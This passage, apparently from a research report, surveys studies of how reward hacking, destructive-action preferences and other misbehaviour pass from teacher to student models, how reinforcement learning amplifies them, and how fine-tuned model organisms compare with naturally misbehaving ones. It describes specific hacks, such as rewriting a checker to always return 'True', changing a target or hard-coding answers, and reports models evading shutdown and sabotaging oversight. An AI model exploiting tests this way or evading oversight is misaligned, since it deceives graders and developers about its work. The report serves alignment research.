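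RL can also teach narrow skills. Xi and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time, including a shopping website and a household simulator. Averaged over the five, the smaller model's score rose by about 51 points in the environment it trained in and by about 3 points in the others. The larger model gained about 41 and 3 points, respectively. Training the larger model on a grid world reduced its shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. They didn't train imitators for comparison, but their results rule out the simple view that RL produces general skill and SFT produces memorisation.

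The variety of a stand-in's training tasks seems to matter at least as much as whether it learns by imitation or RL. A small model trained only on bug fixes, whether on recordings of a frontier agent or with RL, may be a poor guide to how a frontier agent handles email.

### What a distilled agent can stand in for

On tasks like those in the recordings, a distilled agent can stand in for the teacher in studies of visible habits, such as how it plans, which files it opens first and when it declares a task finished. Because SFT trains the student to do things as often as the teacher does, a student trained on unfiltered recordings might even show a common habit at close to the teacher's rate. That rate is the hardest thing for researchers to learn from a small model trained with RL. The match should be worst late in long tasks and after mistakes.

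But anyone who has the recordings can count the teacher's habits in them directly. Researchers build a student to do what the teacher's owner doesn't allow, such as examining a model's internal activity or training it further, and imitation gives the least assurance that the student will match the teacher in those respects. Suppose two frontier agents both rerun the tests before finishing in 95% of their attempts, one because RL rewarded it and the other because its developer included the habit in example data. Their recordings could be indistinguishable, and so could students trained on them. In a new environment that rewards speed, one teacher might drop the habit much sooner than the other, and we couldn't learn which by testing the students.

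Imitation can also miss the teacher's rare behaviour. If a teacher tries a trick once in 100,000 attempts, there is about a 5% chance that 5,000 recordings contain it. Further RL could still make the trick common in the teacher, but the student's chance of trying it depends mostly on the open model it started from. So two agents that look the same across 5,000 tasks could respond very differently to the same further training.

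Researchers could measure how serious this is by distilling a large open model into a smaller one and giving both the same additional RL. If their habits changed in the same direction, that would be some reason to trust distilled agents as stand-ins for studying how frontier agents respond to training, as well as how they behave.

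## Do a teacher's bad habits pass to the student, and what does later reinforcement learning do to them?

A student trained on recordings of a frontier agent can learn to cheat from it, even if the agent cheats rarely and researchers have filtered the recordings. Later RL can make a rare copied hack common. The best evidence is *Countdown-Code* (March 2026), which traces one hack from teacher to student and then through RL.

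### A puzzle with an exact true reward

The task adapts the arithmetic game Countdown. A model must reach a target number using each of a few given numbers exactly once, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with the function that checks the answer. The model returns both files and can edit either.

The proxy reward is 1 if the returned checking function accepts the answer. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. A hack is an attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Checking the solution takes only simple arithmetic, so the researchers could identify every hack exactly.

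They first trained eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters directly with GRPO. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

The researchers then collected about 16,000 attempts by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it occasionally cheated, and the filter kept the cheats that passed. These made up about 1.2% of the data, or roughly 187 examples. Nobody had planted them, unlike the examples used to make a model organism.

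After SFT on this data, the models still hacked almost never. RL then changed some of them within 100 steps:

| Model | RL alone | SFT on o4-mini's attempts, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Did not learn to hack | Over 96% in the final evaluation |
| Qwen3-8B | Did not learn to hack | Over 96% in the final evaluation |
| Qwen3-4B | Did not learn to hack | Under 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Did not learn to hack | Under 20% |
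| Llama-3.1-8B | Did not learn to hack | Near zero |

When the researchers removed the cheating examples before SFT and repeated the same RL on Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. The small share of cheating examples therefore caused the earlier hacking, not SFT in general.

Even so few examples could matter, because a student that copied o4-mini's 1.2% hack rate would produce about three hacks in each training step of 256 rollouts. Like o4-mini, it would also tend to hack on puzzles it couldn't solve, which is where GRPO reinforces a hack most. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but one recorded attempt fits it. Qwen2.5-7B tried several combinations, wrote that it had found no valid solution, and then replaced the checking function with one that always returns "True".

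Consistency training, which has no proxy reward to exploit, often reduced hacking in the smaller models Africa and Mani studied, so further training doesn't have to amplify a hack the student copied from its teacher.

### How many bad examples does it take?

In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the SFT data at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. After RL, the approximate hacking rates were:

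| Model | 5% hacks | 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80%, reached sooner |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

*Countdown-Code* concludes that the effect of hacks in the data depends on their proportion. Alexandra Souly and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to corrupt a model, regardless of the dataset's size. The fixed-size experiment can't show whether proportion or number matters, because in a dataset of 2,000 examples, a larger proportion of hacks is also a larger number.

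In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B stayed under 20% after training on about 187 hacks among 15,599 examples. In the other, it reached about 80% after training on 100 hacks among 2,000. This supports the emphasis on the proportion of hacks, although the larger dataset also gave the model more training overall.

With RL alone, Qwen2.5-3B hacked in about 60% of its final attempts, but when it first went through SFT on data with 5% hacks, the rate levelled off at around 19%. The mostly honest examples may have taught it to solve more puzzles, so it had less to gain from hacking. Distillation could therefore make a stand-in hack either more or less than it would have under RL alone.

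### The teacher's hack or the student's own?

Two of the models cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B, which had imitated o4-mini before RL, rewrote the checking function in almost every hack. Qwen2.5-3B, trained with RL alone, always changed the target instead. Given the puzzle above, it calculated 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and replaced the target of 57 with 175.

o4-mini had also rewritten the checking function, so the 7-billion-parameter model probably learned the trick from it. But the two models differ in size as well as training, and the larger one might have preferred to rewrite the test anyway. Qwen2.5-3B would allow a better comparison, since it learned to hack both with and without SFT on hacks. The researchers didn't report which hack it used after SFT.

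If the explanation is right, a distilled agent may use its teacher's hack rather than the one it would have learned in its own training. This could mislead someone who uses the agent to test an environment. For example, making the checking function read-only would stop the hack Qwen2.5-7B used, so the environment would look safe, but a model could still earn full reward by changing the target.

The habit also carried over to ordinary programming problems. Among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that hacked rose during SFT and RL from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. On these problems, the models hard-coded the expected answers. The researchers take the change of method as a sign that the models had learned a general willingness to exploit tests. However, the language model that judged the solutions was instructed to look only for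 hard-coded answers, so the results don't show whether the models also rewrote the tests.

Another study, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, found that fine-tuning a student on the outputs of a model that had learned to cheat made the student cheat more. IBM Research describes it in *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*. The study trained models with RL in four environments with loopholes. In one, the models graded their own answers, and when audits were rare they learned to claim they were always right. In another, they could change the field that held their score.

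According to IBM Research, learning one exploit also helped models discover others faster. The article gives no rates for either result, so they are hard to compare with Countdown-Code's. If the second result holds widely, an inherited hack could lead a student to hacks its teacher never used. There was little reason for that to happen in the Countdown experiment, where the inherited hack already worked on every puzzle.

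### Habits that pass through filtered data

Removing every visible hack may not be enough. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. A teacher that preferred owls generated number sequences, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls too. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, also covers teachers with broadly misaligned behaviour.

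Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether an agent's preference for certain actions can spread in the same way. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which it was right to delete something. This was the teacher.
2. The teacher wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as searching records or producing reports.
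3. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words such as "delete", "remove" and "wipe".
4. They trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the remaining plans. This was the student.
5. They gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could choose a destructive action or a reversible one.

The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate varied greatly between the three training seeds, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

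Part of this increase came from the teachers' planning style rather than from a habit of deletion. The fine-tuned teachers wrote short plans that committed to one action immediately, and students that copied this style sometimes chose a destructive one. Even a student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks chose a destructive action in 16.4% of trials. Dang and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the agent could investigate before acting and its actions took effect.

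| Model tested | Destructive action first | Episodes that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to choose reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the teacher trained to delete | 24.9% | 33.9% |

This is much better evidence that the preference itself passed to the students. But they nearly always obeyed when instructions explicitly forbade destruction.

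The effect also appeared in larger models when teacher and student were copies of the same model. In the single-turn test, the rate rose from 3.8% to 33.1% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 6.6% to 22.8% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The evidence from more realistic shell tasks is weaker. On TerminalBench, which has agents complete tasks in a working terminal, the student chose the unsafe file permission first on two of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions. The original model never chose it, but Dang and colleagues accept that the difference could be noise because there was only one run.

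A language model checked the filtered plans for hints of deletion and removed only one of 1,200, but the preference still spread to the student. It may have spread through the selection of plans that survived the filter, which checking plans one at a time could not detect. The filter discarded 39% to 84% of the teacher's plans, and in one run the student saw plans for only 22 of the 60 tasks.

### Must teacher and student share a base model?

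Newer evidence suggests that subliminal learning doesn't require the teacher and student to share a base model, but is much stronger when they do. Cloud and colleagues had written in 2025 that it happens only with a shared base model. That would have made it irrelevant to most distilled stand-ins, because a frontier agent and its open student almost never start from the same one.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small teachers a preference for an animal and trained students on numbers the teachers generated. They counted a student as a clear success if it gave the animal's name a higher probability than every comparison student did. The last column gives the median increase in that probability among the clear successes.

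| Teacher and student | Clear successes | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason for the gap. A teacher's trait corresponds to a direction in its internal activity. Shifting the same model's activity in that direction makes it better at predicting the teacher's outputs, even on unrelated subjects, so a student that shares the teacher's base model learns to shift that way. Part of the direction is specific to the model, so the shift helps less in predicting text from a different model.

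The gap between same-model and different-model pairs may disappear when a student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each token. Tang and colleagues found transfer with this method in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. A company can use this method to distil its own models, but an outsider with only recorded text can't.

The evidence for transfer between model families is weak. When Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the Llama teacher's filtered plans, its average rate of destructive choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but the rate fell to 3.6% with one of the three seeds. They didn't run the control students on Qwen. On Llama, those controls raised the rate by about 6 to 15 points without any preference for deletion, so writing style alone could explain Qwen's increase.

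When a student is trained on a frontier agent's recorded text, hacks that appear openly in that text are therefore a bigger concern than hidden signals. Neither study of hidden signals put its students through RL afterwards, so nobody knows whether RL would amplify what they learned. RL should amplify a habit only if the habit earns reward, and deleting files usually wouldn't.

### Larger students may learn bad habits faster

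*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) suggests that experiments on small students underestimate how easily a large one picks up bad behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were harmful. They then measured how much worse each model's behaviour became.

Larger models learned significantly more from answers to harmful requests and from politically slanted answers. If the study used natural logarithms, its estimate for harmful requests implies that going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters adds about 0.24 to a 0-to-1 harmfulness score. Larger models also tended to learn more from a third kind of data, which taught them to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, but that trend could have been chance.

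Google's Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less of the bad behaviour. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation might be responsible, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually vulnerable. The harmful examples in this study were not reward hacks, and the models are now more than two years old.

Countdown-Code's results fit the trend only loosely. After imitating o4-mini, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models hacked far more than the 4-billion-parameter one, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked. Size also wasn't the only difference, because the researchers trained all the weights of the models with 3 or 4 billion parameters but only a small set of added weights in the larger ones. If the trend holds for reward hacks, a developer who finds 1% contamination harmless in a small student can't assume the same of a large one.

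### Did the open model find the hack or inherit it?

These results complicate even experiments that involve no deliberate distillation, because an open model may have learned from a stronger model's outputs before a researcher downloads it. DeepSeek's distilled models and Alibaba's ROME agent, which trained on recordings of Claude, are openly documented cases. Developers of other models may have used such outputs as training examples or collected them from the web. If one of these models hacks during RL, it may have discovered the hack itself, or RL may have amplified behavior it had already copied.

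Testing a model before RL won't necessarily reveal whether it picked up a teacher's bad habits. In Countdown-Code, models almost never hacked before RL, whether or not they had imitated o4-mini. Likewise, nobody has shown whether Wong and colleagues' model learned its rare pre-RL hacks from other models' outputs or from somewhere else.

Using older models, as *From Rebound to Remedy* did, helps rule out hacks left over from earlier RL, but not hacks learned by imitation. The paper also trained two newer models in the same environment, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which ended with hacking rates of 79% and 75%. These rates show that newer models hack there too, but they don't show how much of the hacking comes from earlier training.

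Inheritance matters most when researchers treat a small model as independent confirmation of a frontier result. Suppose a frontier model learns to rewrite tests, and a small model trained on its outputs later does the same under RL. The small model may only have copied the behavior. Inheritance could also distort predictions of when hacking will begin, because a model that has already seen a hack can start using it sooner.

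A student's earlier exposure to hacks matters less when the question is whether hacking can occur in a model with a realistic training history. Frontier models also learn from text that may describe or demonstrate hacks, so a stand-in without this exposure could be less realistic. But an experiment with an exposed model can't establish what RL alone would produce.

To help tell whether a model copied a hack from its teacher or learned it during RL, researchers can search Olmo's public training data for examples of the hack, although a search would miss a hidden signal. They can also repeat Countdown-Code's comparison by training two copies of an early checkpoint, one on a teacher's unfiltered recordings and one on the same recordings without the hacks, and then giving both the same RL. The simplest option may be to invent a loophole that no teacher could have demonstrated, like Prime Intellect's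 secretly rewarded words. A model that exploits such a loophole can't have copied that hack, though it could still have inherited a general tendency to look for loopholes.

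## Are models fine-tuned to misbehave like models that learned to misbehave?

Researchers who want to study a misbehaving model often collect examples of the misbehavior and train a model on them with SFT. This is quicker and more dependable than RL, which may never produce the misbehavior. In *Countdown-Code*, six of the eight models trained directly with RL did not learn to hack. Many model organisms are made with SFT, including the ones in which consistency training often reduced hacking at smaller sizes but increased it at 70 billion parameters.

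Fine-tuning a model to misbehave trains it on examples that someone else chose, whereas RL trains it on its own attempts. The resulting faults could look identical on the task itself but still differ in how far they spread to other behaviour, or in how they change the model internally.

### Teaching a model to hack by example

Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, applied the shortcut to reward hacking. They used SFT to train GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, on over a thousand examples of hacks on short, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The trained models also hacked in new settings. They chose less knowledgeable graders, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them a high reward. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to hacking. It wrote fantasies about establishing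 a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands, and tried to evade shutdown. This broader misalignment was weaker in the Qwen models, so someone with access only to those would have underestimated it.

OpenAI ran a similar experiment for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and got a different result. It fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming answers that changed the tests, skipped them or hard-coded the expected output. The model scored 0% on the paper's main misalignment test. The two experiments used different models, tasks and graders, and any of these could explain the different results. Both trained a model on reward hacks with SFT, though, so knowing that a model organism was trained this way doesn't tell us how broadly it will misbehave.

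The wording of training examples can change how far a behaviour spreads. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on maths solutions that put the final answer in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training example began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. A sentence that didn't mention boxing, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", raised it to 62.5%, and the researchers don't know why. If an irrelevant sentence can have this effect on a formatting habit, how far an installed fault spreads may also depend partly on incidental wording in the training data.

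### The same company, both methods

The OpenAI paper also produced emergent misalignment with both SFT and RL. For SFT, the researchers trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 wrong answers in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, or on insecure code. For RL, they trained o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and compared it with a copy whose grader rewarded right ones. Later RL checkpoints became incoherent, so the researchers tested the latest one that was still mostly coherent.

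| | GPT-4o, trained with SFT | o3-mini, trained with RL |
|---|---|---|
| After training towards wrong answers or insecure code | Broad misalignment | Broad misalignment in many of the subjects |
| Effect of starting from a model without safety training | Little difference | Substantially more misalignment |
| After training that taught test hacking | 0% on the main test | 0% on the main test |
| Deception about tools and sabotage of oversight after learning to hack | Both increased | Both increased |
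| Invented answers about events after the training data ended | Increased | Did not increase |

The first row is good evidence that emergent misalignment isn't limited to SFT. Rewarding o3-mini for wrong answers in a narrow domain made it misbehave more widely, even though a reward carries far less information than a worked example. But the grader rewarded wrong answers on purpose, so the model didn't have to discover a loophole. The experiment is closer to using RL to train a model to misbehave than to watching misbehavior develop.

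The hacking experiments in the lower rows test the shortcut better, because o3-mini actually learned its hacks from a grader that missed them. SFT reproduced most of the pattern, including the absence of broad misalignment. Its only wrong prediction was an increase in invented facts. The match is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of models, and o3-mini, unlike GPT-4o, reasons at length before answering.

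It also suggests a way to interpret Yudelson and Ivanov's result, in which SFT on insecure code misaligned Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b but learning to hack through RL did not. The two kinds of training differed in content as well as method. Insecure code harms an unsuspecting user, while hacking a test mainly cheats a grader. In OpenAI's experiments, content mattered more than method, since wrong answers led to broad misalignment under both SFT and RL, and hacks led to it under neither.

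The training method did affect how much safety training protected the models. Under SFT, GPT-4o became about as misaligned with prior safety training as without it. Under RL, the version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary version. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own attempts. A safety-trained model makes fewer harmful attempts for RL to reinforce, but SFT supplies the harmful answers regardless. A model organism built with SFT could therefore make safety training look less protective than it would be under RL.

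### Is the change inside the model the same?

The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to see what had changed inside GPT-4o. One feature was most active on text quoting morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. They propose that a model learns many characters from ordinary text, and that training on bad answers strengthens a character who would give them.

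The feature was also more active in the GPT-4o model that had learned to hack than in its honest counterpart, though both scored 0% on the main test. When the researchers mixed bad examples into good ones, the feature's activity rose once 5% of the data was bad, while misalignment appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature might therefore give early warning of a problem that behavioural tests miss.

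The evidence of a similar change under RL is that o3-mini models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes mentioned other characters in their written reasoning, including "AntiGPT" and an "edgy persona". This fits the same explanation, but written reasoning and internal features are different kinds of evidence, and they came from different models, so they don't establish that SFT and RL changed the models in the same way.

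Misbehaviour instilled by fine-tuning may also be easier to remove than learned misbehaviour. Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to reduce a misaligned GPT-4o to 0.1% misalignment on OpenAI's main test. In Claude, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that training on human feedback removed learned misbehaviour from conversation but not from complex tasks. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because OpenAI's main test used conversational questions, on which Claude would also have appeared to behave well.

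### Marks left by the method

If SFT leaves marks that ordinary training doesn't, a tool for finding hidden faults could do well on model organisms and badly on real models. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such marks in 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method compares a model organism with the model it came from:

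1. Give both models 10,000 passages of random text unrelated to the fault.
2. Record the internal activity of a middle layer on the first five tokens of each passage.
3. Subtract one model's activity from the other's and average the result over all the passages.
4. Translate the average difference into words, or add it to the model's activity while it writes and see what comes out.

For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, step 4 produced words such as "stocks" and "investments". When Minder and colleagues added the difference while the model was writing a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about doubling your returns instead. An automated investigator given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

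Minder and colleagues attribute the marks to overfitting. When every training example shares a subject, the model can reduce its loss by favouring that subject all the time. Removing this bias made models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which supports this explanation. Mixing unrelated data into the training removed most of the marks, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

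These marks come from narrow training data, and RL can be narrow too. A small model trained by RL only on LeetCode problems might have similar marks. A frontier model trained in thousands of environments probably has much fainter marks from any one environment.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the training method affects what tools can find. The researchers used seven methods to give models of about 1 billion parameters harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Some methods used SFT, and others used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The most realistic method built the quirk into the model developer's original preference data. The researchers adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method.

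The tools still performed very differently on models that behaved alike. No training method consistently produced the easiest models to read across quirks, tools and base models, although the realistic method often produced quirks that were harder to find. The researchers also distilled the quirks into students with a different base model from the teacher's, and the tools generally found far less in these students. Both the students and some of the easier models had learned from transcripts, so SFT alone can't be what makes a quirk easy to read. A tool's success on an ordinary model organism is therefore weak evidence that it would find a habit that a distilled agent inherited.

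### Can model organisms be more natural?

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, proposed testing every model organism for side effects before using it. Besides checking its general knowledge and conversation, they measure two kinds of naturalness:

- **Reasoning.** The organism and the original model solve the same maths problems, and a third model tries to tell whose reasoning is whose. An accuracy of 50% means that it can't.
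- **Internal activity.** Minder and colleagues' method produces a list of words from the difference between the two models. The smaller the share of words related to the planted fault, the more natural the organism.

On the first measure, 80 published model organisms that had learned a hidden decision rule through SFT scored only 46.7% as high as the original model. Retraining with DPO improved the score significantly. The organisms had also lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, which matches a finding in *Shared SFT Lessons* that training on reasoning written by a different model can damage a student's abilities.

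Wang and colleagues also planted biases in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered medical questions, such as a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients. DPO again did less damage than SFT. Mixing in ordinary chat data, which Minder and colleagues had recommended in a similar form, made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons because the models picked up the chat data's style. But these models already had almost no readable traces of the fine-tuning, so mixing could do little to reduce them.

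Their main remedy is to blend the organism's weights with the original model's:

merged weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × organism's weights

Setting *q* = 1 leaves the organism unchanged, and setting *q* = 0 removes the planted bias. In the example reported in detail, the bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as at 1, and became too weak to use only at 0.6 or below. As *q* fell, the model's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning moved back towards the original's. For all three biases, merged organisms had the best combined scores.

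The remedy works by its own measures. But "natural" in those measures means close to the original model, so blending in the original's weights is bound to improve the scores. A frontier model may reason very differently after months of RL from the model it started as, so an organism that stays close to its own starting point could score well and still be a poor likeness of a frontier model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could over-optimise for these measures.

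Tools also don't look consistently better or worse on more natural organisms. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, one tool found more in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Medical organisms that conversed better tended to show weaker signs of the gender bias (−0.40), while those with better medical accuracy tended to show stronger signs of the racial bias (0.49). Researchers therefore can't correct for artificiality by assuming that real faults are always somewhat harder to find.

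None of these three studies included a model that had learned its fault through RL. They show that installed faults differ from one another, but not which kind, if any, resembles a learned one. Researchers could test this by training a small model with RL until it learns a hack and recording its attempts. They could then fine-tune a copy of the pre-RL model on those recordings until it hacks equally often, and compare how the two models behave in other situations and what interpretability tools find inside them.

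### What installed faults are good for

The best argument for installing a fault is that the researcher knows it is there and can check whether a tool finds it. If a tool finds nothing wrong with a frontier model, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the tool failed. In one exercise that Szablewski and colleagues describe, teams of investigators examined a model without knowing what its trainers had planted, and some found its hidden objective.

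Installing faults also makes it practical to audit many models repeatedly. Wang and colleagues audited 163 organisms three times each, which would be a very large undertaking if each had to learn its bias through RL. They found that an auditor working only from conversation did better when the model mentioned the bias in its reasoning (rank correlation 0.79), a pattern they couldn't have found with two or three organisms.

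SFT can also reveal an effect before anyone sees it under RL. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on insecure code, and OpenAI then looked for it in o3-mini and found it. A result from a model with a fault installed by fine-tuning is a good reason to run the RL experiment, but it can't replace that experiment for estimating how often RL would produce the fault.

### Grading how far a result carries

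In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of dangerous AI behaviour on external validity, the extent to which a finding holds outside the experiment that produced it. Three raters considered whether each study used a narrow set of models or tasks, whether its conditions were unrealistic, and whether its prompts brought out the behaviour fairly. They also considered whether the experimenters' choices could have shaped the outcome, and whether the models might have known they were being tested. The possible grades were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient".

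No study received "reasonable" for external validity. Both studies of reward hacking received "caution", as did Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment. In one of the reward hacking studies, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward function in under 1% of attempts. Uuk and colleagues note that such a series might not arise in ordinary training.

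The grades depend heavily on judgement. Two raters thought the other reward-hacking study measured what it claimed to measure, but one rated it "insufficient" on that point. Under stricter scoring, the evidence on reward hacking falls from "weakly plausible" to "speculative", the lowest category. The review also covers only studies found by August 2025, before Anthropic's results from production environments and the attempts to reproduce them.

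The rubric's more basic gap for this report's question is that none of its external validity questions covers how the model acquired the behaviour. A study that installed a hack by SFT could earn a good grade by testing several models in realistic conditions, yet provide little evidence about what RL produces. A study can also reach the top overall category with weak external validity, because it needs "reasonable" on only two of the three kinds of validity. The one study in that category, which found evidence against situational awareness, was rated only "caution" for external validity.

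Uuk and colleagues warn that high external validity may be impossible to achieve responsibly for the most dangerous behaviours, since a fully realistic test of a model escaping its developer's control could cause harm. That limit applies much less to reward hacking, because companies already see it in their own training. Most of this realistic evidence is unpublished, however.

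## Do countermeasures found on small models work on frontier models?

A small model can be useful for testing countermeasures even if it hacks much less often than a frontier model. Suppose a stricter grader cuts hacking from 40% to 4% in a small model and from 90% to 9% in a frontier model. It removes nine tenths of the hacking in both. But countermeasures don't always transfer to larger models. In Africa and Mani's experiments, consistency training reduced hacking in the smaller Llama models but increased it in the larger ones.

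Whether a countermeasure carries over to frontier models depends partly on how it works. If a developer makes the test files read-only, no model can pass by editing them, though a more capable one may find another way to cheat. The effect of an instruction, or of training a model on its own answers, depends on what the model understands and already tends to do, and both change with size and earlier training.

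### From a 4-billion-parameter model to Claude

The clearest direct test is Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. This problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, resembles the one people face when supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. The labels came from a Qwen1.5 chat model with half a billion parameters, which predicted which of two chat answers people would prefer. The strong model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained on those labels, including the wrong ones.

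Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (score after training on the teacher's labels − teacher's score) / (score after training on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that brings it to 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

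Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because they could submit as many predictions for scoring as they liked. Some trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best by chance, and built on it.

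The best method also worked on other subjects, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. Another leading method from the agents reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on programming. This method relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of preference data. The score on held-out data rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues write in the full report that this method had scored 0.78 on the small model. They don't report trying the 0.97 method on Claude. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the study, nonetheless describes the method tried on Claude as the agents' most effective.

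The method they tried works like this:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which answer it prefers, using several prompts and both orders of the answers.
2. Use its preferences to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong.
3. Combine the two opinions into a corrected label, expressed as a probability.
4. Train the strong model on the corrected labels, then repeat the correction using its new predictions.

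The later steps all depend on the first, and on the production data the model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels usefully. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences in the wrong way, because they made the model choose a single letter without reasoning first. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets used to develop them.

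The programming results support this second explanation. One method failed there because the strong model's untrained guesses were poor, even though the model was the same size as before. The change of data may therefore explain the disappointing result on Sonnet 4 just as well as the change of model does.

### What could the Sonnet 4 test have detected?

Wen and colleagues give no sample size for the Sonnet 4 test, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how small an improvement it could have detected. If it used 2,000 comparisons and each version of the model got about 70% right, the difference between the two scores would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points, assuming the scores are independent. A gain of 0.5 points would need about 65,000 comparisons to be statistically significant. Testing both versions on the same comparisons would usually require fewer.

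The size of the original gap, meaning how much correct labels would have raised the score, is missing too. A 0.5-point gain would close half of a 1-point gap but only one fortieth of a 20-point gap. The test probably rules out a large gain from this one attempt, but it doesn't show that the method had no effect.

Researchers who search on small models can also discard ideas that would work on larger ones. The agents' attempts to use RL, or to teach the model through examples in its prompt, mostly failed on the small models. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited abilities and think these approaches might work on more capable ones.

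### Ten remedies on models up to 4.7 times larger

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had more success. It used agents to search for remedies for ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The paper was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which is a stronger claim.

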